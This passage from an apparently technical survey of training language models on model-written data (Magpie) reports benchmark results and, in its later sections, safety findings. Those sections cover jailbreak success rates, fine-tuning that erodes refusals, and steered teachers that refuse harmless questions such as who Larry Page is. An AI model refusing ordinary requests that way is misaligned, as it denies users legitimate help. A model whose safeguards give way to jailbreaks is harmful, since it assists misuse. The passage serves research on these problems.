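Llama-3-8B-Instruct labelled more than half of the queries in Magpie-Pro as requests for information. The next most common categories are creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Magpie-Air has a similar mix with less creative writing. The "information seeking" label covers facts about any subject, so it is little help in judging whether the data favour, say, cookery or law.

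Some of the published examples are familiar, such as the old puzzle of three switches and three light bulbs in another room. Others are odd. One, labelled as information seeking, takes more than 80 words to describe a hot coffee that seems to have two colours, then asks whether the assistant has ever noticed this.

Xu and colleagues write that the mix of tasks matches what people ask for in practice. But queries can differ even when their broad categories match, and two comparisons from 2026 suggest that model-written queries often differ from those people write. Both concern systems that search a set of documents before answering. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares 1,851 model-written questions with 322 from university students. The model's questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the model's, which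 were spread more evenly over the available documents.

*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examines 1,000 queries from the logs of a system in everyday use. They averaged 7 words, and only 21% were well-formed sentences. Queries written by GPT-5.2 averaged 21.5 words. Keyword queries written by GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 6.5 words, but only 0.2% of them were single words, compared with 8.8% of the real queries. None of these queries came from Magpie, and people probably type shorter queries into a search tool than into a chat window. Still, a developer who wants a student model to handle two-word questions should check that the training data contain some.

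The evidence on variety is more favourable to Magpie. Xu and colleagues drew 10,000 queries from each of four datasets and plotted them by meaning in two dimensions. Magpie-Pro covered the areas occupied by Alpaca, UltraChat and Evol Instruct, another model-written dataset. The researchers also ran the Self-Instruct procedure with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that its queries mostly kept to the patterns of the seed tasks. *LongMagpie* reports a similar advantage for questions about long documents, with its queries resembling each other less than those in two rival datasets. These measures show how widely the queries spread, but a dataset may still contain very little about some of the topics it covers.

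### How the settings and the teacher change the mix

Raising the temperature gives rare topics a larger share. Suppose a single token decides between a common topic, with probability 99.5%, and a rare one, with 0.5%. At temperature 1.25, the rare topic rises to about 1.4%. At temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.99, it disappears, because the common topic's probability alone exceeds 0.99. Xu and colleagues measured how these settings affect variety, quality and difficulty, but not the share of each topic.

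System messages have a more direct effect on the queries. Xu and colleagues provide messages for mathematics, code and translation, and one in Japanese that asks for step-by-step help with mathematics.

The subject matter also depends on which model is the teacher. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 models in four families. They prompted the models without a chat template, using 36 openings that named no topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark. Programming made up 27.1% of the output of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models wrote more about literature (9.1%), psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek models wrote about religion more often than the others, but in only 4.6% of texts. Qwen models produced many multiple-choice questions, which Kwon and Zou attribute to exam material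 in the training data.

The programming texts also differed in level, with Claude Opus 4.5 rating 68.2% of those from GPT-OSS as advanced or expert, against 27.6% of those from Llama. Using a larger model from the same family may not change the mix of topics much, since it was almost the same for the GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, but Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse on legal tests, so a developer could still get good legal answers from a teacher that almost never asks legal questions.

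These percentages do not apply directly to Magpie, because the chat template changes what a model writes. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers described time as a river or a weaver when the template was used, while answers without it also included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The request was fixed, so the experiment does not show that the template also narrows self-written queries. In Magpie, a narrow range of answers would still reach the student through the second call, where the model answers its own queries.

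Some of the texts in this collection also bear on recall. One, generated by a DeepSeek model, is a record in the format of ShareGPT, a dataset of users' conversations with ChatGPT. It contains a mathematics question labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt". Kwon and Zou could not tell whether the model had memorised the record or made it up. If it was memorised, the DeepSeek model had learned from another model's answers, and a student trained on its output would learn from both.

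## How much of the teacher's skill the student acquires

In 2024, Xu and colleagues measured how much a model could learn from their data by training the Llama-3-8B base model on sets of 300,000 conversations. They compared the resulting students with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat model Meta built from the same base. Newer models score much higher, but the differences between datasets are still informative.

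### The results of 2024

The two main tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, use a GPT model as judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions drawn from real user interactions. The judge compares the student's answer to each instruction with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the student wins. Such judges tend to pick longer answers, so the score is usually reported as a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for this. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, but it has 500 harder queries and compares the student with an earlier GPT-4. The school mathematics test GSM8K doesn't need a judge, because every problem has one correct answer.

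| Training data for Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 652,000 conversations between people and GPT models | 14.62 | 8.7 | 48.75 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, a mix of 1 million public examples | 12.89 | 8.2 | 67.02 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 22.66 | 14.9 | 52.24 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 25.08 | 18.9 | 47.92 |
| Meta's private data (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 22.92 | 20.6 | 71.72 |

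The Magpie-Pro student beat Meta's model on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on Arena-Hard. The 2.2-point win is small, given that each score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but the student had only SFT on 300,000 conversations, while Meta had used more than 10 million examples and preference training. The student's lead over students trained on other public datasets was much clearer. At most 10 of the 805 test questions, such as "What's the capital of Australia?", closely resembled Magpie queries, which is too few to explain the lead.

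In mathematics, the Magpie-Pro student was far behind Meta's model, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the shortage of reasoning tasks in the data. Adding their reasoning supplement raised the GSM8K score to 63.08%. The student also did poorly on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Under strict marking, it met every condition in only 29.8% of prompts, tied with UltraChat for the lowest score among 15 datasets. Unfiltered Magpie-Pro data gave 33.8%, so the filter's bias toward long answers may have lowered the score somewhat.

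Training on ten times as much data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only slightly, from 21.99% with 300,000 unfiltered Magpie-Air conversations to 22.96% with 3 million. The choice of student mattered far more. After training on the filtered Magpie-Pro data, Qwen1.5-7B scored 15.10% and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.48%.

DPO on Magpie's preference pairs roughly doubled the students' AlpacaEval 2 scores, from 22.66% to 45.48% for the Magpie-Air student and from 25.08% to 50.10% for the Magpie-Pro student, which drew level with GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena-Hard they reached 35.9% and 35.7%. The Magpie-Air student was well ahead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that had written all its training answers. A student can evidently outscore its teacher when a reward model picks out the teacher's better answers. The choice of reward model also matters, since the AlpacaEval 2 scores were only 37.87%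 and 43.49% with FsfairX in place of ArmoRM. Some of the gain may reflect overlap between what the reward model and the GPT judge score highly.

MagpieLM-8B-Chat scored 58.18% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the 48.54% scored by Gemma-2-9b-it, the model that wrote its training answers. However, Magpie-Align warns that MagpieLM-8B-Chat may do poorly on complex reasoning.

The best evidence for the value of self-written queries comes from a comparison that used the same teacher, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to generate 100,000 conversations with Magpie and another 100,000 with Self-Instruct. The student trained on the Magpie data scored 20.17% on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.7% on Arena-Hard, while the student trained on the Self-Instruct data scored 7.21% and 4.0%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater variety of Magpie's queries. But Self-Instruct also prompts for answers differently, so the queries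 may not account for the whole 13-point gap on AlpacaEval 2. A third dataset, with the Self-Instruct queries answered through the normal chat template, would have shown how much of the gap came from the queries.

Queries from other sources can produce an even better student. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct turn each web page into a task by writing either a request to rewrite the page or a question the page would likely answer. A Llama-3-8B student trained on 100,000 of these examples scored 25.33% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.62% for one trained on 100,000 Magpie conversations from the same teacher. The lead was larger on IFEval, at 41.4% against 33.8%. The team was promoting its own method, but it held the teacher and the amount of data constant.

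### Style and capability

Magpie's high chat scores and weak mathematics resemble an earlier result. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts blind and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, code and mathematics, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, however much of this data they were trained on.

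The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time and the student 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT was a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the student's. When asked about two machine learning algorithms, the student gave an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong.

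The warning applies to broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, while training on the broad data lowered it to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The team's preprint, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), referred to the "ineffectiveness" of imitating ChatGPT's capabilities as a whole. The published version uses "limitations" instead.

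Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student doesn't know, the student may even learn to guess. They conclude that a better base model helps much more than additional imitation data.

Magpie data fit this account well. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 100,000 Magpie conversations, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 0.18% to 23.62%, while its average on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code fell from 50.18 to 49.40. Part of the rise in the chat score reflects usefulness rather than style, since a model that answers a question is more useful than one that continues it with another question. But there is little sign that the student acquired the teacher's knowledge. Where Magpie improved a particular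 skill, as with the mathematics supplement, the developer had added data aimed at that skill.

### Who writes the answers

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the queries of the filtered Magpie-Air set but replaced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers with new ones from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The student's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by a third, from 22.66% to 15.01%, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 14.9% to 13.7%. It still beat the students trained by SFT on other public datasets, although its lead over the WildChat student on AlpacaEval 2 shrank to 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues concluded that Magpie's success "depends little on the specific response generator used", but the drop on AlpacaEval 2 is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

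Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored higher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two of the three chat tests that Xu and colleagues report, Arena-Hard (24.3% against 20.6%) and WildBench (33.0 against 29.2), and lower on AlpacaEval 2 (20.69% against 22.92%). It may have been a weaker teacher, as Xu and colleagues call it comparable to Llama-3-8B-Instruct or slightly weaker, but only the AlpacaEval 2 result supports this.

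Model family could also be responsible. Magpie-Air's teacher and the student share a base model, so the teacher's answers may have been easier for the student to learn. Magpie-Pro's teacher belongs to the same family but has a different, 70-billion-parameter base. A shared base also matters for the hidden transfer of traits. Or the judge may have given Llama's answers higher scores for their style, since the length correction does not adjust for tone or layout. The much smaller drop on Arena-Hard suggests that part of the effect is specific to AlpacaEval 2.

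The filter had selected these conversations partly for the length and reward of Llama's answers, while Qwen's replacements apparently were not filtered this way. This difference probably explains little of the drop, because a student trained on unfiltered Magpie-Air data had scored 21.99%. One swap with one student is not enough to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

For its next paper, *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the team had models from six families answer the same 100,000 Magpie-Air queries and trained five small students on the answers. All five did better on both chat tests with Qwen2-7B's answers than with Llama-3-8B's, the reverse of the earlier finding. Even the two Llama students did better on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen2-7B's answers, one scoring 5.41% against 3.79% and the other 7.31% against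 4.80%. None of the five was the Llama-3-8B base model from the first experiment, so the earlier result may still reflect an advantage specific to that pairing.

Sharing a base model with the teacher does not guarantee good results, however. In four of this paper's pairings, the teacher was the chat version of the student's own base model. Averaged over the two tests, that teacher was the best available for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, but the second worst for Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

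The student's score depends heavily on which model writes the answers. With the queries held constant, a Llama 3.1 8B student's scores on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 11.48% with answers from Qwen2.5-3B to 29.73% with answers from Qwen2.5-72B. Jiang and colleagues found the same effect when they replaced Llama-3-70B's answers to 100,000 Magpie queries with GPT-4o-mini's. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 23.62% to 32.61%, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 13.98% to 27.97%.

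### Choosing a teacher

The strongest teacher doesn't always produce the best student. In the same follow-up paper, the Llama 3.1 8B student scored 16.5% on Arena-Hard with answers from Llama 3.1 405B and 21.0% with answers from the 70B model. GPT-4 did worst in a separate test with a mixed set of queries. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 6.63% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on GPT-4's answers, and between 9.52% and 19.20% when trained on answers from each of six open models. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge was biased against GPT-4's shorter answers. If so, these rankings partly measure that bias.

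They proposed a score for choosing a teacher without training a student on each candidate's data:

$$\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here *r* is the average reward of the teacher's answers, *L* is the student's average loss on them before training, and β sets the weight of the loss. The score is therefore higher for good answers that the student was already fairly likely to give. Its ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with the ranking after training, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reward model alone reached 0.87, and two other reward models reached only 0.80 and 0.57, so picking a good reward model mattered much more than adding the student's loss.

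Mathematics performance can be scored without relying on a judge's preferences. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models write long solutions to 5,000 problems, then trained five base models on each set of solutions. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than QwQ-32B on the test problems (88.3% against 85.2%), but all five students scored 10 to 13 points lower when trained on its solutions than on QwQ-32B's. The best teacher for Llama 3.1 8B was a Qwen model half its size. Yang and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting the best teacher from size or family. Scores again depended on the base model: after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 14B scored 77.1% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.1%.

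Their results also count against simply choosing text that the student finds likely, because such text may have little to teach it. They recommend solutions whose tokens have a low probability under the student but still rank near the top of its predictions. Their measure divides the average rank of a solution's tokens by their average surprisal, or negative log-probability:

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})}$$

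Lower values are better. Across the five students, the measure had an average correlation of 0.86 with performance after training.

The best teacher can also depend on the stage of training. For the small models in *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher during pretraining than the stronger Mistral Medium 3, but in post-training the students benefited from the more capable Medium 3.1. A preference-tuned teacher was also consistently better for SFT than one trained with SFT alone. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that in pretraining even a teacher weaker than the student can help, and that making the teacher stronger can harm the student.

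### Letting the student write

In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher grades each token. Developers typically choose a teacher that is a larger model from the student's family, a further-trained version of the student, or both, according to *Compatibility Matters* (2026).

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) compared a teacher closely related to the student with two much stronger ones on 172 programming problems. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, initially averaged 7.10 out of 100. The closely related teacher was a copy of the student that reinforcement learning had improved to 14.65. After ten updates with this teacher, the student averaged 13.55 over three runs. The stronger teachers were Qwen models that scored 30.42 and 34.99, but the student scored below 4 after training with either one. The student's reasoning during training with these teachers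 shrank from around 60,000 tokens per attempt to about 1,500.

The improved copy had assigned the student's original reasoning a higher probability than the stronger models had. Ma used this measure to correctly predict the outcome of a second experiment, in mathematics. The student's score rose from 47.4% to 55.2% with an improved version of itself as the teacher, but only to 48.2% with a stronger 32-billion-parameter teacher. However, both successful teachers were improved versions of their students, and the one in mathematics had already trained on the problems used to teach the student. Ma has not yet tested whether an unrelated teacher that assigns the student's reasoning an equally high probability would work as well.

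Ordinary sequence distillation from the strongest teacher did less damage. After SFT on the teacher's solutions, the programming student's average barely changed, at 6.88, but its best result in five attempts rose from 15.12 to 20.20. The improved copy also took about 747 million tokens to train, compared with 35 million for the student that learned from it. The teacher has to grade text while the student is producing it, so a developer can't use this method with a finished dataset such as Magpie-Pro.

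## Whether refusals and other safety behaviour are passed on

A student learns to refuse mainly from examples in which the teacher turns down a dangerous request. A Magpie-style pipeline produces such examples only when the teacher itself writes a dangerous request, which seems to be rare, judging by the available figures.

### What a safety classifier found in Magpie data

Xu and colleagues checked their datasets with Llama-Guard-2, a Meta model that labels conversations as safe or assigns them to a category of harm. It labelled 99.13% of Magpie-Air and 99.35% of Magpie-Pro as safe. Most of the flagged conversations came under specialised advice, which includes medical, legal and financial advice as well as answers that present dangerous activities as safe. At the rates for Magpie-Pro, 300,000 conversations would include roughly these numbers:

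| Category | Share of Magpie-Pro | Conversations in 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice | 0.446% | 1,338 |
| Intellectual property | 0.074% | 222 |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.049% | 147 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.014% | 42 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.004% | 12 |
| Violent crimes | 0.001% | 3 |

Because the rate is low, the student is trained on few harmful answers but also on few refusals. Even if the teacher handled all three conversations about violent crime perfectly, the training data would contain only three good refusals among 300,000 answers, nearly all of which do what the user asked.

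The classifier may have missed some refusals, because it could count a conversation as safe when the teacher declines a dangerous request. Xu and colleagues do not report how many answers are refusals. Their standard filter probably leaves few refusals, because it drops low-reward answers and favours long ones.

### How often the student refuses

Xu and colleagues used TrustLLM, a benchmark that covers safety, fairness, ethics, privacy and robustness, to compare the student trained on filtered Magpie-Pro data with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards.

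| Prompts | Magpie-Pro student | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 80 | 93 | Higher |
| Requests for misuse | 80 | 85 | Higher |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 52 | 54 | Lower |
| Privacy awareness, normal version | 71 | 33 | Higher |
| Privacy awareness, augmented version | 98 | 100 | Higher |
| Privacy leakage | 87 | 66 | Higher |

The student was easier to jailbreak than Meta's model but did better on two of the three privacy measures. On ethics, it was slightly ahead on two of the four measures and slightly behind on a third, but on the fourth, Social Chemistry 101, its accuracy was 63% against 94% for Meta's model. Xu and colleagues describe the student as better on ethics, which overstates these results.

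These figures don't show how much of the teacher's behaviour reached the student, because the comparison doesn't include scores for the teacher, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. If the teacher refuses 95% of these jailbreaks, the student lost a good deal of that behaviour. If the teacher refuses 80%, the student matches it, and the gap between the student and the 8B chat model only reflects differences between Meta's 70B and 8B models.

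It is also unclear why a student with so few labelled refusals in its training data refuses four jailbreaks in five. The data may contain refusals that the classifier missed, or the base model may have learned to refuse from web text written by other assistants. The student may also have generalised from the teacher's cautious tone in ordinary answers. Testing the base model, and a student trained on the same data with every refusal removed, would help distinguish these explanations.

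### Losing refusals that a model already has

The Magpie-Pro student started from a base model, so it had no safety training to lose. Many developers instead fine-tune an aligned model for a particular task. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that such fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) takes this result as its starting point. A student's safeguards can therefore weaken even when its new data contain nothing harmful and its teacher is safe.

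Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100,000 Magpie conversations about code, written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 55.7% to 57.7%. They report only coding scores for this model, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning weakened its refusals.

Lee, Park and colleagues report a clearer case of loss in *THINKSAFE* (January 2026), a paper on restoring the safeguards of reasoning models. One method they tested, SafeChain, trains a student on reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1, a 685-billion-parameter model, using only answers that a safety classifier has approved. After this training, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 41.2% of the forbidden requests in the StrongReject test, up from 8.3%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. The same data helped some students that had been much less safe to begin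 with. For example, the rate for a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 54.0% to 46.3%.

SafeChain's selection rule may explain part of this. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the procedure samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if the classifier accepts all five. If the teacher answers a prompt safely with probability α, the rule keeps that prompt with probability α⁵. At α = 0.5 that is about 3%, so the rule discards most of the prompts on which the teacher sometimes fails. The remaining data are mostly easy cases, and a student that already refuses well has little to gain from them.

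### Refusals a model writes for itself

Lee and colleagues start from the idea that a model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognise the harm. Their method, ThinkSafe, asks the model to use that ability and then trains it on the result:

1. The software puts an instruction before each harmful prompt, for example "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
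2. A frozen copy of the model writes its reasoning and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction.
3. Llama-Guard-3, a newer version of the classifier used on the Magpie data, removes unsafe answers.
4. The model trains on the remaining answers, paired with the original prompts, so it learns to refuse without the instruction.

The prompts come from SafeChain's dataset, and the model writes only the answers. In Magpie, a teacher shapes a student through both the prompts and the answers it writes, so this experiment covers only the effect of the answers.

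Lee and colleagues justify the use of the model's own answers with a short calculation. Let *p* be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, α the probability that the classifier accepts an answer, and *p*⁺ the distribution of the accepted answers. Now take any other distribution *r* that contains only acceptable answers, such as the filtered output of another teacher. Among the acceptable answers *p* = α*p*⁺, so log(*r*/*p*) = log(*r*/*p*⁺) − log α. Averaging over *r* gives

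$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the unavoidable change from giving up unsafe answers. The second is zero only if *r* equals *p*⁺, so the model's own accepted answers require the smallest change. The refusal instruction, however, alters the mix of accepted answers to harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues put an upper limit on this distortion and show that their method gives a smaller divergence than another teacher only under certain conditions. They acknowledge that a small divergence does not guarantee a good student.

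The results for Qwen3-4B are typical of the larger Qwen models. HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak measure the percentage of harmful answers. XSTest consists of safe prompts that look dangerous, and the table gives the percentage that the model refused. The last column gives average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | XSTest | Reasoning |
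|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 8.3 | 43.0 | 0.8 | 74.5 |
| SafeChain (DeepSeek-R1's answers) | 43.7 | 41.2 | 39.7 | 2.0 | 73.9 |
| STAR-1 (1,000 selected examples from a larger teacher) | 33.7 | 5.8 | 35.2 | 6.8 | 74.6 |
| ThinkSafe (own answers) | 9.6 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 77.2 |

Smaller models gained less. After the same training, Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful answers to 40.4% of the HarmBench prompts, down from 68.4%. STAR-1 made the distilled Llama model safer than ThinkSafe did, but harmed its reasoning more. All the harm scores favour ThinkSafe somewhat, because the classifier that judged the three tests of harmful answers, Llama-Guard-3, also selected ThinkSafe's training data.

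The table does not isolate the effect of self-written answers, since the methods also differ in how they select and elicit their data. Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Each wrote refusals under the same instruction, then trained on the other's data. The main safety score is the average of the three harm rates and the rate of wrong refusals, so lower is better. The DeepSeek model improved by 14.3 points when trained on Qwen's answers and by 8.0 points when trained on its own. But its reasoning got worse with Qwen's answers, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on the DeepSeek model's answers. Refusal behaviour can evidently pass between model families, and another model's answers sometimes improve safety more than the student's own, so the case for self-written answers rests on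 preserving the student's other skills.

Two variations show which parts of ThinkSafe's method matter. Without the refusal instruction, and with SafeChain's rule of five safe answers, Qwen3-8B's average score worsened slightly from 19.6% to 21.3% (lower is safer), compared with 4.5% under ThinkSafe. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals, the distilled 8B model's score worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%, but the smallest Qwen model became slightly safer. The method also assumes that earlier alignment has left some knowledge of safety in the model, so it may fail on a base model, the usual starting point for a Magpie student.

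### Where the student should stop refusing

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (September 2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about the same election. They accidentally came close to building a model that refuses everything, which would get a perfect score on harmful prompts. They started from the ThinkSafe recipe and generated about 40,000 harmful political prompts, working down from topics to subtopics, intentions and the asker's persona.

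When López-Ávila and colleagues tried each prompt once with a refusal instruction, 8,009 prompts (19.9%) did not get an acceptable refusal. The usual procedure drops such prompts, although they may be the ones on which the model most needs training. The researchers instead retried them with progressively stronger instructions until only 79 still lacked an acceptable refusal.

Training on the completed set raised refusals of harmful political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%. The effect extended beyond politics, as the average rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak fell from 26.3% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. The low rate of unsafe answers is therefore weak evidence that the student learned to recognise harm, because a general reluctance to answer would also produce it.

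Adding harmless conversations to the training data reduces this problem, especially when the model being trained wrote the answers. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced harmless answers from SafeChain with Qwen3-8B's own, after a classifier had confirmed that they were real answers. Wrong refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. In a second comparison, where the training set also included generic refusals for the difficult prompts, they fell from 25.2% to 4.4%. The datasets did not match perfectly, so part of the difference may have other causes. The model also became slightly less safe. The advantage of a model's own answers is consistent with ThinkSafe, where they disturbed the model's other behaviour least.

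A student model does not learn exactly which requests to refuse from general harmless data, so the researchers generated pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one acceptable. They tested the model on 1,539 pairs from a separate source. With the paired data, wrong refusals of the acceptable prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. Whether this trade-off is good depends on the product, since a school might accept it while the operator of a public election service might prefer more caution.

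Ordinary Magpie data supply only the harmless side of such pairs, with plenty of questions answered in full. A developer who wants the student to refuse harmful prompts would have to add those prompts to the data.

### Copying a teacher's refusals without its excesses

The teacher in Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, refuses almost everything. To build it, the researchers ran a chat model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and compared its internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. From the difference they extracted a "refusal direction" **d**, which they added to the activations **h** at one layer for every token:

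$$\mathbf{h}^{*} = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{d}$$

The resulting teachers refused between 96.5% and 100% of 805 harmless instructions. One declined to explain who Larry Page is, saying it could not help with hacking or fraud, and another called cleaning a showerhead unsafe. Sequence distillation from such a teacher on everyday questions would produce a useless student.

SafeSteer instead uses on-policy distillation on 100 harmful prompts. The loss covers only a set *S* of 50 tokens that the steering makes much more likely:

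$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log \frac{p_s(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Here *p*s and *p*T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token *v*. To choose the tokens, Li and colleagues had the teacher write refusals and recorded which tokens the steering had boosted most at each position. Using only the first token of each refusal, they found words such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With the first seven tokens, the list shifted to words that give a reason for refusing, such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful".

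After training, the students still refused few of the harmless instructions (1.2% to 4.0%, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before). Across seven safety tests, the average share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but barely changed for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (3.75% to 3.54%). All four students were already fairly safe, so the experiment shows that a small improvement is possible without over-refusal, but leaves open whether the training can teach refusals to a model that does not already refuse harmful prompts.

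The student may have avoided the over-refusal because it trained only on harmful prompts, or because the loss covered only 50 tokens of the vocabulary. When Li and colleagues extended the loss to the whole vocabulary, performance in mathematics and programming tended to get worse, but they did not repeat the test for refusals of harmless prompts. A developer therefore can't tell which of the two choices is essential.

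In one failed variant, the researchers selected the 50 tokens from answers by the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of the steered teacher, and the list consisted mostly of line breaks. Training on it raised the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 1% to 75%. According to Li and colleagues, this happened because the model's safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If they are right, fine-tuning on harmless conversations could also weaken safeguards by making a helpful opening more likely, though their experiment did not test this.

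### Toxicity, stereotypes and privacy in distilled reasoning models

In June 2026, Kini and colleagues looked at a wider range of behaviour by comparing reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same family and size. DeepSeek had distilled four of the reasoning models from its own reasoning model, R1. In a summary comparison, the chat models handled 80% of harmful prompts safely, compared with 20% for the distilled models.

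The results for toxicity and stereotyping were more mixed than the averages suggest. For toxicity, each model continued 1,200 offensive openings, and an automatic scorer rated the text. For stereotyping, a judge model counted how often each model endorsed statements such as "Rich people are smelly." The table gives results with neutral system messages, as percentages.

| Distilled model | Toxicity: chat model | Toxicity: distilled | Stereotyping: chat model | Stereotyping: distilled |
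|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 11.9 | 23.3 | 16 | 39 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.6 | 15.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 19.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 14B | 27.4 | 22.4 | 0 | 0 |

Kini and colleagues report that average toxicity rose from 17.7% in the chat models to 20.3% in the distilled models, but the chat average includes a fifth model with no distilled counterpart. Across the four matching pairs, the average rose only from 20.0% to 20.3%, because large increases in two models offset decreases in the other two. Toxicity also varies less among the four distilled models than among the chat models, perhaps because training on answers from the same teacher, R1, moved their toxicity towards R1's level. This is a guess, since the study did not test R1, although Shimabucoro and colleagues also observed changes in toxicity after training on model-written answers.

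Average stereotyping rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, but almost all of the increase came from the smallest model. When the system message pushed the models to attack a particular group, the distilled Llama 8B endorsed far fewer stereotypes than its chat counterpart (22% against 79%). These figures don't clearly show a single inherited bias.

Privacy improved, as it had on two of the three measures for the Magpie-Pro student. The prompt listed email addresses or other personal details of five people and then asked for one of those details. When the prompt also contained three examples of an assistant refusing such questions, the distilled models leaked the information in 5.1% of cases and the chat models in 22.4%. With three examples of an assistant answering them, the rates were 49.7% and 96.5%. With no examples, however, both groups leaked the information in more than 80% of cases.

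The study treats three other models separately because their developers trained them on reasoning examples by SFT. If a model wrote those examples, this training differs little from distillation. With neutral system messages, these models' rates of toxic text were 40% to 44%, compared with 12% to 33% for their chat counterparts. Their average was still 40.9% when the system message prohibited toxic content.

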